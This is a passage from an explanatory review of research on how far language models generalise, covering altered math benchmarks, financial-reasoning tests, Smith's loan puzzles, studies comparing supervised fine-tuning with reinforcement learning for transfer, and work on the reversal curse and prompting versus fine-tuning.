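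All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion weights, and none was recent. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports results for larger models on GSM8K questions with altered meanings. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by between 2.8% and 12.2%, and Grok 3's by between 1.1% and 14.0%, depending on how strictly the researchers filtered the altered questions. The 1.1% drop could be due to chance. Changing a question's meaning can also make it harder, so these drops are weaker evidence of memorisation than a drop after a change of names.

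### The clause that shouldn't matter

In the most widely quoted result from *GSM-Symbolic*, adding a statement that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65%. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong about a repeat of the experiment.

Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the questions with added clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones for the repeat. On all 945, scores dropped about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 questions whose added clauses it judged truly irrelevant. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored at most two points lower than without the clause, a difference chance could explain.

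Some of the rejected clauses were plainly bad. One stated that officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, so a model could reasonably change the player's total. But another gave last month's sale price, which most shoppers would know to ignore, so the filter may also have removed questions that were fair but difficult.

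Testing models on clauses that another model could easily dismiss is also somewhat circular. A second, looser filter using Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses, and the drop still disappeared. But the two filters often classified individual clauses differently. Asking people to answer all 945 questions would be a better way to identify the misleading clauses.

The post concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe leading models, but in its repeat of the test, the 2024 version of GPT-4o also handled the filtered clauses. So the original test probably exaggerated the problem from the start, and this comparison provides little evidence about how much models have improved since.

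### Easy problems and correct definitions

In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a problem that is harder to dismiss as ambiguous. It states how many brothers and how many sisters Alice has, then asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is also his sister.

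Most leading models' success rates fluctuated strongly when the details of the problem changed but its structure and difficulty stayed the same. Many models scored close to zero on the problem despite high scores on standard tests. The models could handle control problems of a similar form, so their failures are unlikely to come from trouble reading the sentences or the numbers.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, did clearly better, but their results still fluctuated, which suggests they had not reliably grasped the rule. However, the reasoning models that Nezhurina and colleagues name, o1-mini and DeepSeek R1, are much older than the article's publication date suggests, so we can't tell from these results whether current models fluctuate as much.

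Another kind of test keeps the concept but changes the task. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) tested whether models could define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology and then use them. The models usually gave correct definitions, but they often failed to recognise examples or produce their own. A model might correctly explain a rhyme scheme and then write lines that don't follow it. People also do this, so a fair comparison would give both tasks to students.

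### Finance questions from templates

*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) uses 290 templates to test financial calculations across 58 topics. In one, the model is given the sum an investor receives at the end of an investment and must work out how much of it is interest. The table shows two versions with invented figures.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum received | $10,000 | $7,500 |
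| Yearly rate | 6%, compounded twice a year | 4%, compounded four times a year |
| Length | 3 years | 2 years |
| Amount originally invested | $10,000 / 1.03⁶ = $8,374.84 | $7,500 / 1.01⁸ = $6,926.12 |
| Interest | $1,625.16 | $573.88 |

The division in the fourth row is the present value formula for a single payment, although the question doesn't use the term.

The researchers generated ten versions of each template and evaluated 26 models, most of them on all 2,900 questions. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the right figure. GPT-4.1 did best, with 84.7% correct, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 83.3% and GPT-5 got 82.0%. Xie and colleagues report results by broad area of finance, not by topic, so there is no separate score for present value.

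These scores mostly measure near transfer, because a compound-interest question with new numbers is still a familiar type of problem. But a model that had only memorised the answers to particular training questions could not get four-fifths of these right.

The researchers also examined mistakes on a sample of 200 questions. GPT-5-mini made 39, including 15 calculation errors and 19 errors in applying a financial concept. In one, an investor had $47,408 of a $60,427 portfolio in one type of asset and wanted to raise that share to 80%. GPT-5-mini set up the equation as if the investor were adding new money, and got $4,668. The investor only needed to move about $934 of existing money.

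Some other mistakes were only disagreements over convention. In one, the model subtracted the old value from the new, while the template did the reverse. Experts found and corrected faults in 29 of the templates, but most templates had only one expert reviewer, so a few faults may remain.

Specialised training did not guarantee a better result. Finance-Qwen, a small model with extra training in finance, answered 31.6% of the questions correctly, while a general-purpose model from the same family answered 65.4% correctly. Part of the gap reflects formatting rather than financial knowledge, because Finance-Qwen often produced answers in an unusable format.

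Professional exams have longer problems. Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, tested 23 models on a mock version of Level III, the last of the Chartered Financial Analyst exams. It had 60 multiple-choice questions and 43 essay questions about realistic cases, such as managing a wealthy client's investments. The questions were behind a paywall, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.9%, above the estimated pass mark of 63% to 65%.

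These totals slightly overstate each model's performance, because they combine its best multiple-choice result with its best essay result, even where they came from different prompting methods. The essay marks seem sound, though, since a certified human grader gave the same answers an average of 5.6 points more than GPT-4.1 did.

Exam and template questions generally make it clear what sort of calculation they require. To test how much such help matters, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, gave models long company accounts and asked for tables of financial measures, with or without the formulas. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 70.7% of the tables right with the formulas and 38.2% without them.

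The scoring makes this fall look larger than it is. A table counted as correct only if every figure in it was right, and the average table had 7.75 figures. If errors were independent, the chance of getting a single figure right fell only from about 96% to 88%. Some formulas may also have indicated which accounting convention to use, which even an expert would need to know. Still, the result fits the experiments on people, who often failed to use something they knew until they got a hint.

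### Smith's advice questions

In March 2025, Smith and two students asked four chatbots 12 financial questions, Mind Matters reported. An answer earned a point if both the analysis and the arithmetic were right, and half a point if only the analysis was. Out of 12 points, ChatGPT-4o got 5, DeepSeek 4, Grok 3, and Gemini 1.5.

One question was whether to buy a $999.99 television through a plan with 12 monthly payments of $175.50. If the first payment is due after a month, the monthly interest rate i satisfies

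175.50 × [1 − (1 + i)⁻¹²] / i = 999.99

This gives about 13.85% a month, or 166% a year. DeepSeek instead divided the extra cost of $1,106.01 by the price and reported 110.6%. That calculation treats the buyer as owing the full price all year, when each payment reduces the debt.

All four models compared the total payments with the price, and Smith and his students marked all four answers as flawed. But the comparison leads to the right decision here. The plan costs more than the cash price at any discount rate below 166%, so almost nobody who can pay cash or borrow elsewhere should accept it. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that the model's recommendation was bad.

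Other answers would have misled people. Only DeepSeek considered the timing of the payments when asked when to start collecting Social Security, the US state pension, and it miscalculated the present values. When asked for the first-year return on buying a home to live in, all four models reported losses of 6.68% to 16.33%, because they counted the costs of owning but not the rent that the buyer would no longer pay. The home question involves a different principle from present value, but the models failed in a similar way. They could presumably have subtracted the rent if the question had mentioned it.

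GPT-5 got 82.0% of the *FINCHAIN* questions right. But when Smith asked it to choose between borrowing $24,000 for a car for one year at 10% and for twenty years at 1%, it recommended the one-year loan. According to Mind Matters, the twenty-year loan is better for anyone who can earn more than 0.48% a year on the money. As with the refrigerator loan, GPT-5 could probably do the calculation but didn't use it.

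### Patches or general improvement

Some of Smith's other puzzles test whether a model can detect that nothing has changed. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, quotes several in his blog post *Retroactively Validated Hype*. In one, Abhijit Mahabal told OpenAI's o1 about a new kind of chess in which bishops and knights swap places and each moves as the other normally does. This is ordinary chess with two names exchanged, but o1's answer described it as adding "a fresh layer of complexity". Smith tried a simpler puzzle, tic-tac-toe on a board turned 90 degrees, and the chatbot's answer covered whether a left or right turn would be harder for experts. GPT-5 also failed a version of this puzzle in 2025.

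Readers of Gelman's blog then tried newer models. One reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking immediately identified the trick in the chess puzzle. Another found that Gemini 3 failed in fast mode but, in thinking mode, identified the mistake. Gemini 3 Pro correctly explained that turning an empty board before the game changes nothing, while turning it after every move would produce a different game.

Gelman expects developers to respond to such failures with general improvements, not just a patch for each published puzzle. Some of his readers are more suspicious. One argued that companies produce training data to fix each failure critics find. Another pointed out that the puzzles and their solutions are now online, so they could end up in a model's training data or search results.

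Others replied that "patch" is a misleading word, because nobody can open a model and correct one answer. Developers can train it on handwritten replies, reward better replies, or add hidden instructions to its prompt. Further training on one puzzle also changes the model's answers to other puzzles in ways that are hard to predict, but it doesn't necessarily improve them. Training changed the weights of Han and McClelland's models enough for them to learn eight chess statements, but they still couldn't reverse those statements.

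A controlled comparison could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would write new puzzles based on the same idea, keep them unpublished, and turn off web search. They would test two models on the old and new puzzles, one from before the critics' examples appeared and one from after. If the later model has improved only on the published puzzles, that suggests patching or contamination. If it has improved about as much on the new ones, it has learned something more general.

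The test also needs puzzles in which the change matters, such as chess where the bishops and knights swap starting squares but keep their usual moves. Otherwise a model could do well by always replying that the new game is the same as the old one.

The two explanations can overlap. Suppose developers train a model on hundreds of relabelled games, and it then recognises a relabelled game that was not in the training data. The model would have learned a rule that works across a class of cases, though a critic could still call this a large patch. To find out how wide the class is, researchers would have to test cases less like the training examples, perhaps a contract that merely renames the parties.

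Each model would also have to answer every question many times, because its answers vary. If a model is right with probability p, the chance of n wrong answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that is right 90% of the time still fails one trial in ten. Smith has stronger evidence than a single failure, because GPT-5 made the same mistake on the car loan and on both versions of the refrigerator loan. But by the usual 5% standard, three failures in a row only count against success rates above about 63%. Twenty in a row would lower that limit to about 14%.

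The readers' successes are equally limited evidence. Most were single conversations, and people may be more likely to post a surprising result than a dull one. Smith, by contrast, reported every answer to the three prompts that included the car loan.

The same design would work for his loan questions. Researchers could write unpublished questions about choosing between short and long loans for a boat, a wedding or a new boiler, and give them to older and newer models without mentioning present value. The short loan should be the better choice in some of the questions, so that a model that has only learned to recommend twenty-year loans would get them wrong.

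## Whether post-training in one domain improves others

Researchers can test Smith's prediction on an open model, which anyone can download and train. They measure the model's performance on many kinds of questions, train it on one kind, and measure again to see how its performance on the others has changed.

Most of the experiments below used mathematics, planning or simple games, and none used loans. A program can check the answers in these domains, as it could check a present value calculation.

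### Imitation and reward

Two papers from 2025 suggested that transfer depends on the training method. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained models on arithmetic and navigation tasks, then tested them on written rules and images that differed from those in training. Models trained with RL handled these changes better than those trained with SFT. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues trained models on mathematics and tested them on other tasks. The gains from RL again transferred more widely, and the RL-trained models kept more of their earlier abilities.

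A plausible reason is that SFT pushes a model towards someone else's style and choice of method, while RL works with answers the model already gives, so it can improve the model with less change to its other behaviour.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), at the University of California, Berkeley, found a less clear-cut pattern in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They used RL to train two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, which came from Huan's group. Qwen3-14B-Base had only been pre-trained, while Gemma-3-12B-IT had already been post-trained to follow instructions. They also used SFT to train fresh copies of both models on 40,000 correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

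| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, RL | Gemma before | Gemma, SFT | Gemma, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
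| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 60.2 |

After RL on mathematics, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics and Gemma improved on four. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the tests. Some of these changes were tiny, but Qwen's planning score rose by about 12 points while Gemma's fell by about four. Only Gemma improved on tool use.

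Part of the difference may be that Qwen had more to gain from any post-training. Its score on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, rose from 11.8 to 53.6. A model that has only learned to predict text may not reliably answer a question and stop. Practice on mathematics problems could teach it to do so, which would be a useful improvement that has little to do with mathematics.

SFT did more damage than RL, which is consistent with the 2025 papers. After SFT, Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen got worse on ten. But the zeros in the table exaggerate how much the models forgot. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would get about half right. A model that scores zero is almost certainly failing to answer in the required form. Despite the damage elsewhere, SFT improved Qwen more than RL did on AIME and the science questions.

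Some of the losses after RL also came from changed habits. One ToolUse question asks for five facts about axolotls and requires a single tool call. Before training, Qwen made the call correctly. After training on mathematics, it made the same call but then invented the next steps of the conversation and repeated the call, so the test marked the answer wrong.

### One attempt or a thousand

A higher score doesn't show whether training taught a model something new or made it more likely to use something it already had. GPT-5 had the second kind of gap with the refrigerator loan. Researchers try to separate the two by letting a model attempt each problem many times. Pass@N is the share of problems that it solves at least once in N attempts. If R(x) is the chance that one attempt at problem x succeeds, then

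Pass@N = the average, over all problems x, of 1 − (1 − R(x))ᴺ

A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts adds almost nothing to Pass@1. But the model has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts, so rare successes raise Pass@1024 substantially.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether RL narrows or widens the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL made models more likely to solve a problem when given a few attempts but less likely when given many, as if they had become more reliable on a narrower range of problems. Another group found that longer RL training widened the range. Cheng and colleagues found both narrowing and widening after training on mathematics.

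| Model and test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% | 20.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% |

BoxNet is a reasoning task that was not in the training data, so Qwen's gain there is real transfer from mathematics. The AIME changes at 1,024 attempts are much weaker evidence, because each exam has only 30 questions. Luck could easily explain Qwen's fall on AIME 2024, which comes from two questions. Before training, Qwen solved one of them three times and the other once, and after training it solved neither.

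The researchers compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 attempts at each question. They used a language model to sort the solutions by strategy, counting an exhaustive search, for example, as different from an algebraic shortcut. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, Qwen used three strategies across its 16 attempts before RL and only one of those three afterwards.

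About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 earlier attempts at the same question. This doesn't show that RL invented those strategies, because if a model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that it won't appear in 16 attempts.

### When a favoured strategy helps

Cheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why the same training helps on one task and hurts on another. They treat an answer as two steps: the model chooses a strategy z for a question x, then carries it out. Let π₀(z | x) be the chance of choosing z before training and πₜ(z | x) the chance at time t during training. For a new question x′ and training questions x₁, x₂ and so on,

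πₜ(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × ∏ᵢ [πₜ(z | xᵢ) / π₀(z | xᵢ)]^cᵢ

The fraction in brackets shows how much more or less often the model now uses the strategy on a training question. The exponent cᵢ is the feature overlap between that question and the new one. Each question has a list of numbers φ(x) that describes it to the model, and

cᵢ = φ(x′)·φ(xᵢ) / ‖φ(xᵢ)‖²

The change in preference carries over fully to the new question when the overlap is 1, and not at all when it is 0. The formula does not account for whether the strategy is right for the new question.

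Suppose a model answers questions about money either by discounting the payments or by adding them up. On the refrigerator loan, it discounts 20% of the time before training and 80% of the time afterwards, so training raises the odds of discounting from 1/4 to 4, a factor of 16. On a new question with overlap c, training multiplies the odds by 16ᶜ.

Now take two new questions. The one about the school roof requires discounting. The other asks how much a borrower will repay in total, which requires adding up the payments. Before training, the model discounts 10% of the time on both questions, and it always carries out its chosen strategy correctly.

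| Overlap with the refrigerator loan | Right on the school roof | Right on the total repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% |

The model learns to apply the lesson to both questions, but the lesson is right for only one. If training continues until the model always discounts on the refrigerator loan, even a small positive overlap will eventually make it discount on the other question too.

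With many training questions, their influences add up. Each strategy gets support from every training question it solves, in proportion to that question's overlap with the new one. Let S be the set of strategies with the most support and M the set that would work on the new question. At the end of training, the chance of choosing a strategy that works is

π₀(S ∩ M | x′) / π₀(S | x′)

If S and M have nothing in common, this is zero, and the model has in effect forgotten how to answer. In the loan example, trainers could prevent this by including some questions about total repayments, which would presumably overlap more with the new question and support adding up.

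The formula also applies to the ambiguous training sets discussed earlier. When two loans run for the same time, discounting and adding up both earn the reward, so RL leaves the model's original preference between them unchanged. SFT would instead teach whichever strategy the example solutions used. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is why SFT on another model's solutions did more harm, and why it hurt Gemma more than Qwen, whose teacher came from its own model family.

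The proof needs strong assumptions. The list of strategies and the features of every question are fixed. The training questions do not overlap (or, in a looser version, no question's features are a combination of the others'). RL includes a very small penalty for departing from the original model. The formula for the final chance of success also assumes that training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new question. Real training changes all of these at once. For example, a student who practises discounting gets better at the arithmetic as well as quicker to think of discounting.

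Cheng and colleagues use the theorem to interpret their results, and it broadly fits them. One example comes from a version of Qwen that also trained on 5,000 programming problems. One problem in the test asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a long list, which a program can find quickly by sorting the list first. Before training, Qwen solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. Afterwards all its programs were too slow, even though its average score on the whole test had risen from 19.7% to 31.6%. Measuring the overlaps first and then predicting which scores will rise would be a stronger test of the theorem.

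### Ten planning domains and two new ones

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest failure of transfer. Each problem lists the possible actions, such as moving a truck from one depot to another, along with what must be true before each action and what it changes. It also gives a starting situation and a goal. The model has to produce a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and a program checks every step.

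The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on planning problems from ten domains, such as ferries, parking and stacking blocks, with 4,000 problems per domain for training and validation. The trained model produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same domains, but for none of the 500 problems from two other domains.

The first figure counts against the narrow form of Smith's prediction, since the model solved hundreds of problems it had never seen and so did not have to train on each one individually. The second figure supports his broader claim, since the prompt contained the rules of the new domains and the model therefore had all the information it needed.

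Although the model scored zero in the new domains, some of what it had learned did carry over. Its plans were correctly written and rarely attempted an impossible action, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The score doesn't reflect this learning because the test gives no credit for partly successful plans.

Changes in appearance lowered performance even in the familiar domains. When the researchers replaced meaningful names with labels such as "a_0" in both training and testing, the average fell to 71.4%. Writing the same plans in a shorter format, which would hardly matter to a person who understood how to plan, lowered the average to 72.2% and the block-stacking result from 90% to 4%.

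The researchers also tried RL, rewarding any plan that worked instead of making the model copy one. RL after a short period of SFT brought the average score to 78.1% in the familiar domains, but the score in the new ones stayed at zero, so RL did not show the advantage it had in other studies.

These results come from single runs of a very small model, and scores in some domains fluctuated during training. Ten domains may also be too few. If a model can get good results by learning ten separate routines, training puts little pressure on it to learn a general one.

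### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent is a model that acts in several steps and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained agents by RL in one text-based environment and tested them in four others. The table gives the results for a Qwen model with seven billion weights.

| Trained on | Score there before | Score there after | Average change in the other four |
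|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| Answering questions by searching | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
| Crafting items in a game | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| Household tasks | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| Moving around a grid | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

The average gain was about 41 points in the environment used for training and about three points elsewhere. But agents generalised well to harder tasks within the same environment. An agent trained only on easy shopping tasks improved from 17.4 to 77.5 on the hard ones.

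Transfer was larger between environments that required the same skill. Training on search raised the shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained agent tended to paste the customer's whole request into the search box, whereas the trained one had learned to pick out the important details. Training on the grid lowered the shopping score to 10.3. The grid environment lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that agents came to depend on the list, a shortcut that worked perfectly in training.

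Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, report more losses than gains. They trained a Llama model with eight billion weights at Meta. Two of their environments were also in Xi's study. Training on household tasks lowered their agent's success rate at shopping from 34.4% to 15.2%, whereas in Xi's study the same kind of training raised the shopping score by nearly six points.

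Some of this may be because the Llama model had only just begun to learn the shopping skill it later lost. It could hardly shop at all at first, so Liu and colleagues gave it 20 steps of RL on shopping before the main experiment. But household success also fell, from 25.8% to 10.8%, when the main training was on shopping, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Liu and colleagues also found a simple way to reduce this loss. In half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. With this change, the agent trained on household tasks scored 23.8% at shopping instead of 15.2%, and the agent trained on shopping scored 17.8% on household tasks instead of 10.8%. Both did slightly worse on a box-pushing puzzle, and neither regained the score it had before training. Irrelevant details presumably help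 because the agent can no longer treat everything it sees as part of the task. Learning to ignore the story in word problems may have helped Bassok and Holyoak's algebra students in the same way.

Step-by-step reasoning also helped the agent keep its abilities in other environments, even when it made no difference in the training environment. More realistic training tasks did not always transfer better. After training on the abstract box-pushing puzzle, the agent succeeded on 20.5% of household tasks, about twice its success rate after training on realistic shopping tasks.

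Training in several environments worked better than training in one and relying on transfer. When Xi and colleagues trained an agent on shopping and then on crafting, it scored 82.5 on crafting, slightly above the 80.9 of an agent trained on crafting alone. Its shopping score hardly changed. Agents trained on all five environments in turn did about as well as those trained on a mixture, although they forgot some of the search and household tasks.

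This is good news for someone who wants a competent agent, but it is not transfer, because the agent learned each environment by practising in it.

### Mathematics and conversation

Most conversation has no answer that a program can check, so developers train a separate reward model on people's preferences and use its scores as the reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with rewarding correct answers, using the same RL method and 5,000 prompts for each on a Qwen model with four billion weights.

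RL on conversation improved mathematics scores almost as much as RL on mathematics did. The MATH500 score rose from 71.6% to 79.2% after RL on conversation and to 79.8% after RL on mathematics. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 58.5% to 82.3% after RL on conversation and to 82.9% after RL on mathematics. RL on mathematics had a modest advantage only on the hardest competition problems, with a score of 14.3% against 11.7% for RL on conversation.

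Transfer in the other direction, from mathematics to conversation, was weaker. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of a rival. The win rate rose from 4.3% to 61.2% after training on conversation, but only to 29.9% after training on mathematics. Another model from the same base trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, but reached only 30.3%.

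RL on chat probably brought out abilities from pre-training rather than teaching the model much new mathematics, since Yin and colleagues found that most of the gain in mathematics and programming was in place after only 1,000 prompts. Neater formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the share of MATH500 answers with wrong reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20% after training. The reward model may also have contained some mathematical knowledge, because people tend to prefer correct answers.

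SFT with the same number of examples had the opposite effect. The model's MATH500 score fell to 65.8% after training on 5,000 mathematics solutions and to 46.2% after training on 5,000 conversations. These results clearly show the contrast that the 2025 papers drew between SFT and RL.

### The same procedure in symbols and in words

The other experiments change the task along with the domain, so it is hard to tell what failed to transfer. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) kept the task the same and changed only how it was written.

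The task is to find the shortest time for a job when some steps can overlap. Suppose boiling water takes 10 minutes and cooking pasta in it takes 12, while chopping vegetables takes 5 and making a sauce from them takes 15. Serving takes 2 minutes once both are ready. The pasta is ready after 22 minutes and the sauce after 20, so the meal takes 24. The researchers gave models such problems in ordinary language, as a graph that lists which step leads to which, or as computer code, all of which require the same calculation.

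Models trained on graphs or code usually became good at that form but did not reliably improve on problems in ordinary language. This was true of both SFT and RL, and of models from three families with one to eight billion parameters. Some gains carried over, but scores in the other forms stayed well below those in the form used for training.

A little practice on language problems made earlier training on graphs much more useful. The researchers gave a small Qwen model 40 steps of RL on graphs, then 40 on ordinary language. It got 78.2% of the language problems right, compared with 69.8% for a model that spent all 80 steps on language. A model trained in the reverse order scored only 43.1%. So the graph training had taught the model something about the procedure that it could not at first apply to language problems.

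This result is the best evidence that narrow training teaches a model more than the answers to its examples. If it taught only those answers, the first 40 steps would not have helped, and the model that trained longer on language would have scored higher. The same schedule brought almost no benefit with SFT, so the training method mattered here too. Starting with code raised the score on mathematics problems from 38.5% to 43.5%, and on physics problems, which were not in the training, from 13.5% to 23.0%. When the training was on physics instead, the benefit mostly disappeared.

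Practicing present value on tables of payments might do little by itself to help a model answer a customer's question about a refrigerator. But that practice followed by a few questions in ordinary language might help more than the same amount of practice on customers' questions alone.

### From small open models to frontier ones

Training transferred most reliably to new problems of the same kind, including harder ones. Transfer to other kinds of tasks was more likely when the new task used the same skill, and when training had not rewarded a habit that hurts performance on the new task. RL usually preserved more of the model's existing abilities than SFT, but the planning study shows that switching to RL doesn't produce transfer by itself. Varied training and some practice with the new form of the task helped more consistently.

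All of these models had 14 billion weights or fewer, and within that range size made little difference. In unfamiliar environments, Xi and colleagues found average gains of 3.3 points for a model with three billion weights and 3.4 for one with seven billion. But this pattern may not hold for GPT-5 or its successors. Lin and colleagues excluded larger models from their experiment because those models could already do the task reasonably well without more training.

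Frontier models have also already been post-trained, whereas much of the transfer in Cheng's and Yin's experiments appeared in Qwen models with no previous post-training, which had easy gains available. Gemma is closer to a finished product, and after RL on mathematics it improved slightly at mathematics and got worse on ten of the 14 other tests. A developer who corrected a finished model only on loans might similarly get better advice on loans and small, unpredictable changes elsewhere.

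Developers have no reason to train that way, and the results on mixed environments suggest that they can add loans to a broad training programme without losing much. If a frontier model handles loans, pensions and school roofs equally well, the cause might therefore be transfer or practice on all three, and an outsider could not tell which from its scores alone.

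## Rules learned from text compared with rules given in the prompt

A model might answer a loan question well because it learned discounting in training, or because someone put the formula in its prompt. Models can often do more with a statement when it is in their prompt than when they were trained on it. In Han and McClelland's study, a Llama model could not reverse the chess statements it had learned, but it did almost perfectly when the ranking was in its prompt.

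### A fact that works in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as Uriah Hawthorne being the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. When the name came first in training, GPT-3 gave the right description for 50% of the names but never the right name for a description. It assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, paraphrases and extra facts stated in both orders did not help. Yet GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement in its prompt.

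*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that only a valid inverse counts as a reversal. For example, "Hawthorne is a composer" doesn't imply that a given composer is Hawthorne.

The likely cause is that training on the sentence about Hawthorne makes the title more probable after the name but doesn't directly make the name more probable after the title. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use both halves while answering. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods that reduce the problem and found that reversal works only if training also makes the model predict the item that came first. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

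### The same material in training and in the prompt

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same statements either through fine-tuning or in its prompt, then asked the same questions. One set of statements was about Berglund's invented celebrities. The model had to choose the right name from four, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time.

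The model was almost always right when the statements were in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, which is much worse than guessing. Training had given it a tendency to choose names it had practised producing, whatever the question was. The low score therefore reflects this competing tendency as well as a failure to make the inference.

The gap was smaller on other material. One test used 110 categories of animals and objects, with real relationships but nonsense names, so that "gruds are a type of abmes" could stand for "dogs are a type of mammal". The fine-tuned model reversed some of these statements, probably because related facts in the training data supported the same conclusion. When the material gave only a category's parent category, the model had trouble drawing further conclusions, and putting the material in the prompt hardly helped.

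The researchers then gave a model the training statements in a prompt and had it write out what followed from them, including rephrasings and reversals. Fine-tuning on the original statements plus these inferences brought the celebrity score close to that of the prompt version, and on several other tests this fine-tuning did better than prompting.

The reversed statements contained no information that the originals lacked, and no person had to write them. But they were now in the training data, so this could fairly be called practice rather than transfer. Smith expects that trainers will have to train a model on each question individually. If the same method worked for loans, they could instead explain discounting once and let the model generate the variants.

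Present value is a procedure, though, and most of these tests used facts. Lampinen and colleagues also tried an invented procedure that resembles finding a derivative in calculus. It turns 35ˣ into x³⁵ and sin(x) into "meep(x)", and has a rule for products:

35ˣ × sin(x) → sin(x) × 35ˣ + x³⁵ × meep(x)

With a few examples, prompting worked better than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew. The models did about as well on new combinations of functions as on new examples of familiar combinations. This suggests they had learned parts they could recombine. However, the score measured how closely the output matched the correct text, so partly correct answers received credit.

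All the models in this study were versions of Gemini 1.5, and the advantage of putting the material in the prompt depended on the model's size. The smaller version sometimes did worse this way than after plain fine-tuning.

### Rules that no training example states

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Connecting the Dots* that fine-tuning could work better than prompting. They trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and a place labelled only "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no training example identified the place. When asked what City 50337 was, the models named the right city (Paris, for example) 56% of the time, without writing any reasoning.

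They also trained GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 functions, each with a meaningless name. The model could then write definitions for most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complex ones. It could also work out an input from an output, although it had only been trained to predict outputs from inputs.

The model was trained only on individual answers to one narrow task, with no explanations, but it learned a rule that it could state. This is close to what critics of language models say can't happen.

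Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model avoided the reversal curse here because it already knew how to invert functions, whereas the link between Hawthorne and his composition was arbitrary. More generally, GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and addition in pre-training, so the examples only had to connect a new name to them. The same may be true of discounting.

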